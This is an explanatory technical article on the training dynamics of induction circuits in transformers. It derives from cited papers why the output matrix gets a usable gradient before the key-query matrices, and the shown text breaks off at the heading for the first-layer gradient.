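# Which weight matrices learn first as an induction circuit forms

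## The induction circuit and the matrices that build it

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It lets the model continue a pattern that has already occurred in its input. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in small models with two attention layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that such circuits may account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more preceding text to use.

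The circuit forms early and abruptly. Olsson and colleagues saw most in-context learning appear between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) puts the emergence of induction heads at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Several weight matrices must each take on the right values before the circuit does anything useful, so the abruptness can be misleading. Theory on simplified transformers predicts that the matrices learn in a fixed order, from the output back towards the input.

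### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token $k$ in a vocabulary of $N$ has an embedding $w_E(k)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the models discussed here, each position $t$ also has a vector $p_t$, which the model adds to the embedding of the token at that position. This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every later layer adds its output. A layer's output reaches later layers only through this total.

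Attention moves information from one position to another. At position $t$, an attention head multiplies the residual stream $x_t$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream $x_s$ at each position up to and including $t$ by a key matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one:

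$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s)\big)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\big((W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_r)\big)}, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, x_s .$$

The right-hand formula describes how the head uses those weights. The head averages the streams with them, passes the average through a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. So the query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the stream from those positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can study these two functions separately.

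The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, so theorists usually merge the two into a single key-query matrix. We write $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ for the merged matrices of the first and second layer, and the score becomes $x_t^\top W_K x_s$. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with an output embedding $w_U(k)$ for each token $k$. This gives the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

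### One sequence through the circuit

Take the sequence A B C D A, at positions 1 to 5. The model should predict B.

The first-layer head is the previous-token head. At position 2, $W_K^1$ pairs the position vector $p_2$ with $p_1$, so the head attends to position 1, which holds A. The first layer's value and output matrices, $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$, then transform A's embedding into $W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(A)$, which is added to the stream at position 2. The stream there is now the sum of B's embedding, the position vector $p_2$, and a tag meaning "preceded by A". The head does the same at the other positions, so C gets a tag for B and D gets a tag for C.

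The induction head in the second layer acts next. At position 5, the residual stream contains the embedding of A. $W_K^2$ matches this embedding with the tag for A, which only position 2 carries, so the head attends to B. $W_V^2$ copies B's embedding, again in altered form, and $W_O^2$ turns the altered version into B's output embedding. This raises B's logit, and the model predicts B.

The circuit depends on the previous-token head in the first layer altering A's embedding when copying it. If the head copied the embedding unchanged, the second layer could not distinguish a tag for A from an actual A, and the induction head would attend to both A and the token after it.

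A single attention layer cannot do this in the same way. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to put A's identity at B's position. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) divide the work into a match and a copy. In the notation used here, $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ perform the match and $W_O^2$ completes the copy.

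There is good evidence that the circuit matters outside toy problems. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its embeddings, output layer and tokenizer, and trained it again on 30 million words of different English text. The retrained model did much better than one that started from random weights. Grafting only the lowest layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model recovered 79% of that advantage, compared with 37% for the lowest layer and six random heads. Re-initialising the same parts in the pretrained model left 6% of the advantage. They included the lowest layer because it supplies a constant vector that the previous-token heads need, which the two-head picture leaves out.

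### Gradients and associative memories

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix $W$, written $\nabla_W L$, is a matrix of the same shape. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding weight increased. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number $\eta$, from $W$.

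In practice, the gradient comes from a batch of examples, so it contains sampling noise. Theorists prefer the population loss, which is the average loss over every sequence the data source could produce, weighted by probability. Its gradient has no sampling noise, leaving only the part that reflects the structure of the data.

What should a matrix look like once it has learned its part? Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, answer by treating each matrix as an associative memory, a weighted sum of outer products

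$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

in which each term stores one pair: given the input $u_i$, return the output $v_j$. A small case shows why this works. Store two pairs with $W = v_1 u_1^\top + v_2 u_2^\top$, where all four vectors have length 1 and the two inputs are nearly at right angles, with $u_1^\top u_2 = 0.1$. Multiplying by the first input gives

$$W u_1 = v_1 (u_1^\top u_1) + v_2 (u_2^\top u_1) = v_1 + 0.1\, v_2 .$$

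The matrix returns the right output plus a small multiple of the wrong one. If the outputs also have a dot product of 0.1, then $v_1$ scores 1.01 against this result and $v_2$ scores 0.2, so picking the highest score retrieves the correct output.

High-dimensional random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If the entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, each vector has length close to 1 and two different vectors have a dot product of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.09 for $d = 128$. With 65 pairs stored at that dimension, these small overlaps add up, but a wrong output still typically scores within about 0.14 of zero, while the right one scores near 1. Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix gives another vector nearly at right angles to the original, so an untrained $W_O^1 W_V^1$ can already produce usable tags.

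The same property keeps other vectors in the residual stream from interfering much. Because $W$ is linear, it acts separately on each vector in a sum. If the stream at position 2 holds B's embedding, a position vector and a tag for A, and $W_K^2$ has stored only pairs involving tags, the other two vectors contribute little more than noise. Gradient descent builds sums of outer products when the input and output embeddings stay fixed, so the memory picture describes trained matrices as well as hand-built ones.

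### The trigger-token task

To watch these memories form, Bietti and colleagues wanted data in which some tokens can be predicted from general statistics and others only from the context. They started with a bigram model, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current token, and estimated it from the characters of a small Shakespeare corpus with a vocabulary of 65.

They then changed the rule for a few trigger tokens. For each new sequence, the generator picks an output token for every trigger, in most experiments uniformly at random. It then writes the sequence one character at a time, sampling from the Shakespeare bigrams after an ordinary character and always writing the trigger's output token after a trigger. For example, b might follow every a and s every t in one sequence, while a and t have different output tokens in the next. The output token can't be known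 the first time its trigger appears, but after that the model can predict it with certainty if it finds the earlier occurrence.

The triggers can be the same letters in every sequence or new ones drawn for each. With fixed triggers, the induction head in a trained two-layer model was active only for the trigger letters. With random triggers, it was active for any repeated token, and the model had to balance the copied token against the ordinary bigram statistics. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of the output tokens after a trigger's first appearance when the triggers were fixed, and 95% when they were random. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55%.

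This is a variant of a task that many researchers call associative recall. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note that the same rule still solves such tasks after one consistently relabels the whole vocabulary. The trigger-token data has this property only in part, because Shakespeare's bigrams depend on the specific letters.

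### The simplified model and its target memories

A standard transformer has too many interacting parts for anyone to say cleanly which matrix stores what. Bietti and colleagues therefore fixed most of a two-layer, single-head model:

- Token embeddings, position vectors and output embeddings stay at their random initial values.
- Both query matrices equal the identity, so each layer has one key-query matrix.
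- $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$ stay random and serve only to alter what they carry.
- Training changes $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$, $W_O^2$ and a feed-forward matrix $W_F$, which acts on each position separately after the second attention layer.

The model is still nonlinear in its trained weights, because the softmax of the first layer feeds into that of the second. But each trained matrix now has one identifiable job. For the induction circuit, the three target memories are

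$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top .$$

Here $T$ is the sequence length and $Q$ is the set of possible triggers. $W_K^1$ pairs each position with the one before it. $W_K^2$ pairs each possible trigger with its own tag, and $W_O^2$ pairs the output of $W_V^2$ for each token with that token's output embedding. These formulas put the query on the left and the key on the right. Bietti and colleagues use the transpose when they derive gradients, but the stored pairs are the same.

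The remaining matrix, $W_F$, is for the ordinary letters. It can store the bigram statistics as $\sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j|i)\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$, where $\pi_b(j|i)$ is the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$. $W_F$ is not part of the induction circuit, and Bietti and colleagues removed it in some experiments to study the other three matrices alone.

The formulas specify a pattern but not its strength, which strongly affects the softmax output. A key-query matrix can contain every correct pair and still barely focus the head's attention. Suppose the correct position scores 1 and 99 others score 0. The correct position then gets $e/(e+99)$ of the attention, under 3%. Multiplying the matrix by 10 raises that share above 99%.

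With other position schemes, the first layer's target takes a different form but serves the same function. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses relative positions, with one vector $r_{-1}$ meaning "one step back". The target becomes $\sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top$, and the model no longer has to learn each pair of neighbouring positions separately.

### Four meanings of "learned first"

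When a training run ends with a working circuit, which of the three matrices learned first depends on what we measure.

The gradient norm is the easiest quantity to record. It is the Frobenius norm of $\nabla_W L$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large norm means that the loss is sensitive to some small change in the matrix. It does not show whether that change would help build the circuit, and it also depends on the size of the matrix and the scale of the surrounding weights.

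The gradient signal is the part that does help. If $W_*$ is the target memory of $W$, one can write it as

$$g = -\,\frac{\langle \nabla_W L,\; W_* \rangle}{\lVert W_* \rVert_F},$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. The minus sign is there because descent moves against the gradient. The signal can never exceed the norm, but it can fall far short of it. A gradient of norm 10 at right angles to the target has no signal at all, while a gradient of norm 1 that leads straight towards the target has a signal of 1. Ranking matrices by norm would put the useless gradient first.

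Weight movement is the distance of a matrix from its initial value. It accumulates over steps, so a weak but steady gradient can move a matrix further than a strong one that keeps changing direction. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that, for small initial weights, after $n$ early steps of size $\eta$ the final output matrix has grown in proportion to $n\eta$, the value matrices to $(n\eta)^2$ and the key-query matrices to $(n\eta)^4$.

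Working behaviour, which a user of the model would notice, is a property of the circuit more than of any one matrix. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. Even for behaviour, the date of emergence depends on the measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked both the attention of individual heads and the whole model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences. Accuracy jumped slightly later than attention, since it stays flat until the correct token becomes the model's top prediction.

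A matrix can also store its memory well before the circuit works. Bietti and colleagues measure storage with a recall probe, which feeds the matrix each input of its target memory and records how often the correct output scores highest among the candidates. When they trained $W_O^2$ alone and left both key-query matrices at their random initial values, the probe showed that $W_O^2$ had learned the right associations, but prediction accuracy stayed poor. The head was spreading its attention almost evenly over the sequence.

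### The predicted order

The prediction comes from a theorem by Bietti and colleagues. In a simplified version of the trigger-token task, three gradient steps on the population loss suffice to build the circuit, first on $W_O^2$, then on $W_K^2$, then on $W_K^1$. The order is top-down because the useful part of each key-query gradient depends on associations that the matrices nearer the output must already store.

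Bietti and colleagues' theorem proves that learning can proceed top-down, but they chose the sequence of steps themselves and trained one matrix at a time. It doesn't prove that learning does proceed top-down when all three matrices train together, as they would in a normal run. Muşat and colleagues studied joint training in a model that reduces each matrix to a single number, the strength of its target pattern, and proved that the three numbers still emerge in a fixed sequence. With only one number per matrix, however, the gradient norm equals the size of the gradient signal, whereas the gradient of a real weight matrix can also point in thousands of other directions.

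Someone training a transformer can log each matrix's gradient norm at every step without knowing the target memories. If the norms follow the signal, the norm for $W_O^2$ should rise first, then $W_K^2$, then $W_K^1$. Measured norms may not show this order, because from random initial weights both key-query matrices receive nonzero gradients at the first step, before $W_O^2$ has stored anything that could make those gradients useful.

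## Why the output matrix gets a usable gradient first

$W_O^2$ can start learning at the first training step, while both attention layers are still untrained. Its gradient depends on the difference between two averages of the context, and the correct output token stands out in that difference even when attention is spread evenly over the sequence.

### The gradient of a matrix between fixed embeddings

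Take a single matrix $W$ that receives the embedding of one token $z$ and must predict the next token $y$. The logit of token $k$ is $\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$, and $\hat p_W(k|z)$ is the probability that the model gives to $k$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ with respect to a logit is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \xi_k} = \hat p_W(k|z) - \mathbb{1}\{y=k\}.$$

The last term is 1 if $k$ is the token that came next and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^\top$. Multiplying the two, summing over $k$ and averaging over the data gives Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues:

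$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat p_W(k|z) - p(k|z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\Big].$$

So the gradient is itself an associative memory. The coefficient of each pair $(z, k)$ is the amount by which the model overestimates the probability of $k$ after $z$. Gradient descent strengthens the pairs whose probability the model underestimates and weakens those it overestimates. With nearly orthogonal embeddings, this continues until the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

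In a transformer, $W$ rarely receives one clean embedding, because its input $x$ comes from the residual stream. Lemma 2 covers this case by grouping the terms by class. In the direction of descent, the result is

$$-\nabla_W L = \sum_k p_k\, w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=k], \qquad \hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{p_k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p_W(k|x)\,x\big] .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of examples whose right answer is $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the average input over those examples. The other average, $\hat\mu_k$, weights each input by the probability that the model currently gives to $k$. A model with $W=0$ gives every token probability $1/N$, so if all answers are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is just the overall average input $\bar\mu$. One step of size $\eta$ then pairs each output embedding with a difference of averages:

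$$W_1 = \sum_k w_U(k)\,\delta_k^\top, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{\eta}{N}\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu) .$$

Anything in the input that is independent of the answer contributes equally to $\mu_k$ and $\bar\mu$, so it cancels in $\mu_k - \bar\mu$. Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where the position $t$ is random and independent of $y$. The average position vector is the same for every $y$, so $\mu_k - \bar\mu = w_E(k) - \bar w_E$, where $\bar w_E$ is the average token embedding. After one step, the correct token scores about $\eta/N$ and every other token scores within about $\eta/N^2$ of zero, whatever the position.

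### The first step on $W_O^2$

To apply this to the induction circuit, Bietti and colleagues simplify the trigger-token task further. Each sequence has one trigger, all tokens are equally common, and the loss counts only the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence, at position $T$. The answer $y$ is the token that followed the first occurrence. They set both key-query matrices and $W_O^2$ to zero, so that attention is uniform and $W_O^2$ receives an average over the whole sequence:

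$$x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_V^2\big(w_E(z_t) + \varepsilon_t\big).$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ collects the position vector and the output of the untrained first layer.

Now compare sequences whose answer is $k$ with sequences in general. They have the same distribution everywhere except at the position after the first trigger, call it $t_o$. That position holds $k$ when the answer is $k$, and a random token otherwise. The difference between the two averages is therefore one token's worth of embedding, divided by $T$. Lemma 2 turns it into

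$$W_O^2 \approx \frac{\eta}{NT}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top + \frac{\eta\,\tau}{NT}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\big(W_V^2\, W_O^1 W_V^1\, w_E(k)\big)^\top ,$$

leaving out small terms in $\bar w_E$. The first sum is exactly the target memory of $W_O^2$, with every token paired with itself. The factor $1/N$ is there because each token is the answer in one sequence out of $N$, and the factor $1/T$ because the output token fills one position out of $T$.

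For $N = 65$ and $T = 256$, the strength is $1/16{,}640$, or about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per unit of step size. It is this small because the entire signal is one extra copy of the output token in 256 positions. An ordinary token appears about four times in such a sequence by chance, while the output token appears about five times. Only averaging over many sequences separates this difference from chance variation in the counts.

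Starting $W_O^2$ at zero matters because a unit step stores such a small score. At $d=128$, a random initial $W_O^2$ gives unrelated pairs scores of about 0.09, roughly 1,500 times what a unit step stores. Training from a random start therefore needs either many steps in the same direction or a very large step.

The second sum in the formula is a spurious association. With uniform attention in the first layer, each position $t$ receives a faint tag, of weight $1/t$, for every token up to and including $t$. Every position from $t_o$ onwards therefore carries a trace of the output token, and these traces add up to

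$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=t_o}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\Big].$$

$\tau$ is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the output token first appears halfway through the sequence, and close to 1 if it is equally likely to appear anywhere. As a result, $W_O^2$ learns to predict $k$ both from $k$ itself and from a tag for $k$.

In the sequence A B C D A, a finished induction head attends to position 2, which holds B and a tag for A. With $\tau = 0.69$, this $W_O^2$ would raise A's logit by 69% as much as B's. B would still have the higher logit, and Bietti and colleagues expect further training to remove the spurious increase in A's logit once attention is focused. The spurious part also accounts for some of the gradient, so at $\tau = 0.69$ the gradient signal of $W_O^2$ on the population loss is about 82% of its gradient norm.

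### A test of the counting argument

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) has a precedent for this derivation in machine translation. It studies attention in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, and approximates early training with a model that averages all the input words. At the start of training, the rate at which this model learns to translate input word $i$ as output word $o$ depends on how often the two occur in the same sentence pair, minus the average of that count over all output words. As with $W_O^2$, the model can learn what to output for a word before it learns which input words to attend to.

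The approximation holds reasonably well on real data. Snell and colleagues trained models with attention frozen at uniform and ranked the input words by how strongly each one alone predicted the correct output. On a set of film reviews, the word that a normally trained model attended to most was in the top 5% of this ranking 53% of the time, against 5% by chance. On a small English–German translation set, the figures were 31% and 7%.

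They also built a task in which the counting signal vanishes. The model had to copy its input, and every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so every input word occurred with every output word equally often. Some of the 20 training runs failed to learn to copy. When each input instead contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, every run succeeded. The first sum in the formula for $W_O^2$ would also lose its signal if every sequence contained every token equally often. The circuit starts to form because the output token must be in the context, while other tokens appear only by chance.

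### Why predictions stay near chance

After this first step, $W_O^2$ holds the right pairs, but the model still predicts badly. With uniform attention, the useful part of the memory gives each token a logit proportional to the number of times it appears in the sequence. The output token appears about five times. At least one of the 60 or so other tokens usually appears eight or more times, so it outranks the output token. A larger step multiplies all these logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

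Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, measured the effect in a 50-token version of this task. They fixed the first attention layer to always attend to the previous token, and trained only the second layer's attention and output matrices. Training the output matrix alone for about 2,500 steps aligned it with the ideal one, but accuracy reached only 16%, compared with 2% for guessing. One output step followed by one attention step gave 100% accuracy. When they took the attention step first and then trained the output matrix for 2,500 steps, accuracy was 26%. The single steps used very large step sizes, 625 for the output matrix and 25,000 for attention, as expected from the tiny strengths calculated above.

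Besides its early signal, $W_O^2$ has the advantage that training it alone is a convex problem while the attention weights stay fixed, because the logits are linear in $W_O^2$ and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with a suitable step size it approaches the lowest loss available under uniform attention. That loss is still high, because averaging over the context loses the information about which token followed the trigger. The key-query matrices sit inside a softmax, so their training problem is not convex.

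Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that attention can't learn first in a simpler task, where a one-layer model must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol out of $d$. From a zero start, one step on the output weights puts the target symbol ahead of the others by $\eta/(d-1)$. The gradient of the attention weights is proportional to this lead, so without the lead it contains no information about the target. They showed that for any initial output weights, there is some target symbol for which a single attention step, followed by the best possible output layer, leaves the loss above a fixed constant. The constant in the proof is only 1/6,912, so the experiments are more persuasive. Accuracy was 76% when attention was trained first and 100% when the output weights were trained first.

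One task in the same experiments was an exception. When four attention heads had to find two symbols, training attention alone reached 94%, slightly better than the 93% from training the output for one step, then attention, then the output again. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights already favour a target symbol, which gives those heads a useful gradient from the start, without any output training.

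### One-step recall with finite data

The formula for the first step assumes infinite data and nearly orthogonal embeddings. Bietti and colleagues checked how much of each it really needs by computing the memory directly from samples. For each token $k$, they averaged the contexts that preceded $k$ as an output token, subtracted the average over all such contexts, and asked which token's embedding best matched the difference:

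$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{k = \arg\max_{k'}\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k')\big)^\top(\mu_k - \bar\mu)\Big\}.$$

$R_1$ is the share of tokens for which the best match is $k$ itself, and it approximates the recall of $W_O^2$ after one gradient step from zero. The sequences had five random triggers with uniformly chosen output tokens, and each batch contained 32 sequences of 256 tokens, or 8,192 tokens. A few batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, were enough to extract the signal. Recall improved with more data, and it also improved with a larger dimension $d$ because embeddings overlap less in higher dimensions.

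This experiment was easier than the full model in one way, because its contexts contained only token embeddings, without position vectors or first-layer outputs, so the spurious association could not arise. In a companion experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained $W_O^2$ alone with ordinary gradient descent. Learning was again faster at higher dimensions, and at $d = 128$ a few iterations were enough if they tuned the step size. At low dimensions, an untuned step size slowed learning further.

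### The feed-forward matrix learns just as early

$W_O^2$ is not alone in having a usable gradient at the first step. The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ reads the residual stream at the current position, which contains the current token's embedding at full strength. To learn the ordinary bigrams, it needs nothing from the attention layers, and Lemma 1 applies almost directly. The first step stores the pair "$j$ follows $i$" with strength

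$$\eta\; p(i)\,\Big(\pi_b(j|i) - \frac{1}{N}\Big),$$

where $p(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$. Suppose $i$ makes up one token in 65 and $j$ follows it 30% of the time. The strength is then about $4.4 \times 10^{-3}$ per unit step, some 70 times that of a pair in $W_O^2$. Almost all of the difference is the factor $1/T$, which $W_F$ avoids because it doesn't average over the context.

When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, the loss on ordinary tokens dropped in the earliest iterations, well before the induction circuit worked. This early drop also helps justify their simplified analysis, because once $W_F$ has learned the bigrams, most of the remaining avoidable loss is on the output tokens after triggers, the only predictions the simplified loss counts.

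### Signal and noise in the first gradient

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of matrix when the gradient comes from a finite sample. They changed the task so that the token after each occurrence of a fixed trigger is the sequence's output token with probability $1-\alpha$ and a generic token with probability $\alpha$. The generic token is the same in every sequence, so a model can predict it without looking at the context, as it can predict "the" after "in".

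Their theorem concerns a one-layer model with a feed-forward matrix and a value matrix, which plays the role of $W_O^2$ here. Both matrices start at zero and take one gradient step on $m$ sequences. The margin is the generic token's logit minus the highest other logit. It is about $\eta\alpha$ through the feed-forward matrix and about $\eta\alpha/N$ through the value matrix. The sampling error stays below the feed-forward margin once $m$ exceeds a multiple of $\ln N$, but the bound for the value matrix requires $m$ of order $N$, up to logarithmic factors. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, it shows that this many sequences are enough, but not whether fewer would be. The $N$-fold gap between the margins does not depend on that bound.

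The same calculation applies to the pairs that the induction circuit needs. The means derived by Chen and colleagues imply that, after the first step, each token's pairing with itself exceeds its pairings with other ordinary tokens by $(1-\alpha)^2/N^2$ per unit step. Without the generic token, this is $1/N^2$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for $N = 65$. That is four times the figure for a trigger with a single earlier occurrence, because here the trigger recurs about four times in 256 tokens, usually along with a copy of the output token.

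At $\alpha = 1/2$ the lead falls to a quarter of that, and by the paper's variance formula the corresponding gradient entry varies between sequences by about 50 times the lead. Averaging over a couple of thousand sequences, or four or five batches of 512, reduces the noise to the size of the lead. For the feed-forward matrix's trigger-to-generic pair, the mean and the variation are both 0.5, so a single sequence is enough.

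A two-layer transformer trained with $\alpha = 1/2$ followed this pattern. It predicted the generic token with probability close to 1 after about five steps, and only later learned to attend to the output token and lower the generic token's probability to a half. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the probability of the correct output token rose to about 0.98, so the generic association was stored mainly in that layer. Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters ranked "the" among their top predictions after a preposition by about step 10, roughly a hundred times earlier than their induction heads emerged.

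In the one-layer model, the key-query matrix receives no gradient at the first step because the value matrix is still zero, so changing the attention weights would not change the output. Its first updates come a step later and are of order $1/N^2$, compared with $1/N$ for the value matrix and a constant for the feed-forward matrix.

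## How the second and then the first attention layer get their gradient

$W_O^2$ can learn from an even average over the context, but the two key-query matrices, $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$, can't, because they only change where the heads attend. Moving attention lowers the loss only if the head already turns the information at the new position into a better prediction. $W_K^2$ therefore depends on $W_O^2$ for its gradient, and $W_K^1$ depends on both.

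### The gradient of $W_K^2$ at zero

With $W_K^2 = 0$, the second layer attends evenly to all $T$ positions. Let

$$v_{k,t} = w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, x_t$$

be the amount that position $t$ would add to the logit of token $k$ if the head attended to $t$ alone. Under even attention, the logit $\xi_k$ is the average $\bar v_k$ of these amounts. Raising the attention score $u_t = x_T^\top W_K^2 x_t$ moves a little attention to $t$ from everywhere else, so

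$$\frac{\partial \xi_k}{\partial u_t} = \frac{1}{T}\,(v_{k,t} - \bar v_k).$$

Combining this with the derivative of the cross-entropy gives Lemma 4 of Bietti and colleagues, written here in the direction of descent and with the query on the left:

$$-\nabla_{W_K^2} L\,\Big|_{0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}\{y=k\} - \hat p(k|X)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{k,t}\; x_T\,(x_t - \bar x)^\top\Big].$$

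Here $X$ is the whole input to the layer and $\bar x$ is the average of the $x_t$. Each term pairs the query at the last position with the key at position $t$. Training strengthens this pairing if attending to $t$ would favour the correct token more than attending to an average position would.

$W_O^2$ enters this formula only through $v_{k,t}$, but it multiplies every term. If $W_O^2$ is zero, the gradient is exactly zero, whatever the data.

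If $W_O^2$ is random, the gradient is nonzero but has no systematic direction. At $d = 128$ the $v_{k,t}$ are random numbers of about 0.09 in size, and they are no larger on average when position $t$ holds $k$ than when it holds another token. The gradient's component along the target memory depends on how far the average of the 65 values that match a token with itself exceeds the average of the rest. This excess is about $0.09/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.011$ in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the gradient is as likely to push $W_K^2$ away from its target as towards it. Once $W_O^2$ has stored its pairs at strength 1, the excess is 1 and always pushes $W_K^2$ towards its target.

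*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows the same dependence in a different task, where a one-layer model must predict the fourth token of a short sequence. The calculation assumes that the value matrix has already stored its associations at strength $\beta$. One step of size $\eta$ on the key-query matrix then creates a gap of order $\eta\beta/6$ between the score of the useful position and the scores of the other two, and there is no gap when $\beta = 0$.

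### How a trained $W_O^2$ picks out the answer's position

After its own gradient step, $W_O^2$ makes $v_{k,t}$ approximately equal to a constant $\alpha$ if position $t$ holds token $k$, and to zero otherwise, while the predictions stay close to $1/N$. A single step from zero gives $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$. Putting this into Lemma 4 removes most of it, because the terms containing $1/N$ add up to a multiple of $\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)$, which is zero. What remains is

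$$-\nabla_{W_K^2} L\,\Big|_{0} \approx \frac{\alpha}{T}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,:\,z_t = y} x_T\,(x_t - \bar x)^\top\Big].$$

Gradient descent thus raises the attention scores of the positions that hold the right answer. Position $t_o$, just after the first trigger, always holds it. With 65 tokens and 256 positions, about four others hold the same token by chance.

Raising the score at $t_o$ helps on later sequences only if the key at $t_o$ identifies it as the position after the trigger. In a finished circuit, the previous-token head adds information about the trigger to that key, but this head has not formed yet.

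### The trace that an untrained first layer leaves

The untrained first layer attends evenly, which leaves faint tags of weight $1/t$. These tags gave $W_O^2$ its spurious association, but they are useful for $W_K^2$ because the position after the trigger carries a tag for the trigger.

To isolate the effect, Bietti and colleagues simplify the model for this step. The keys contain only the output of the first layer, and the queries and values contain only the token embedding and the position vector. Take the sequence C D A B E A, where A is the trigger and B at position 4 is the answer. The gradient compares the tags at position 4 with the average over all six positions:

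| Tag for | Weight at position 4 | Average weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trigger) | 0.250 | 0.186 | +0.064 |
| B (answer) | 0.250 | 0.103 | +0.147 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.408 | −0.158 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.242 | +0.008 |
| E | 0 | 0.061 | −0.061 |

In this sequence, the tag for B stands out more than the tag for A. But in other sequences with trigger A, random tokens take the places of B, C, D and E, so only the tag for A gains consistently, and $W_K^2$ learns to pair A with its own tag.

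In a long sequence, the trigger's tag exceeds its average weight at $t_o$ by roughly

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\frac{T}{t_o} - \ln\frac{T}{t_o}\Big).$$

This is never much below $1/T$, wherever the trigger falls. It is $1.3/T$ if the first trigger comes halfway through, the case Bietti and colleagues use for their estimate. If the first trigger is equally likely to be anywhere, early triggers raise the average to about $4/T$.

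Because the trace is faint, the gradient of $W_K^2$ is small. If $W_O^2$ has already reached strength $\alpha = 1$, a step on $W_K^2$ strengthens each trigger's pair by about $4/(NT^2)$ per unit of step size, or $9 \times 10^{-7}$ for $N = 65$ and $T = 256$. That is 64 times less than $W_O^2$ gained per unit in its own first step. A working previous-token head would give the tag a weight of 1 at $t_o$, which would make the gradient of $W_K^2$ about 60 times larger. So $W_K^2$ would learn much faster if $W_K^1$ learned first, but it can start learning before then.

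### The gradient of $W_K^1$

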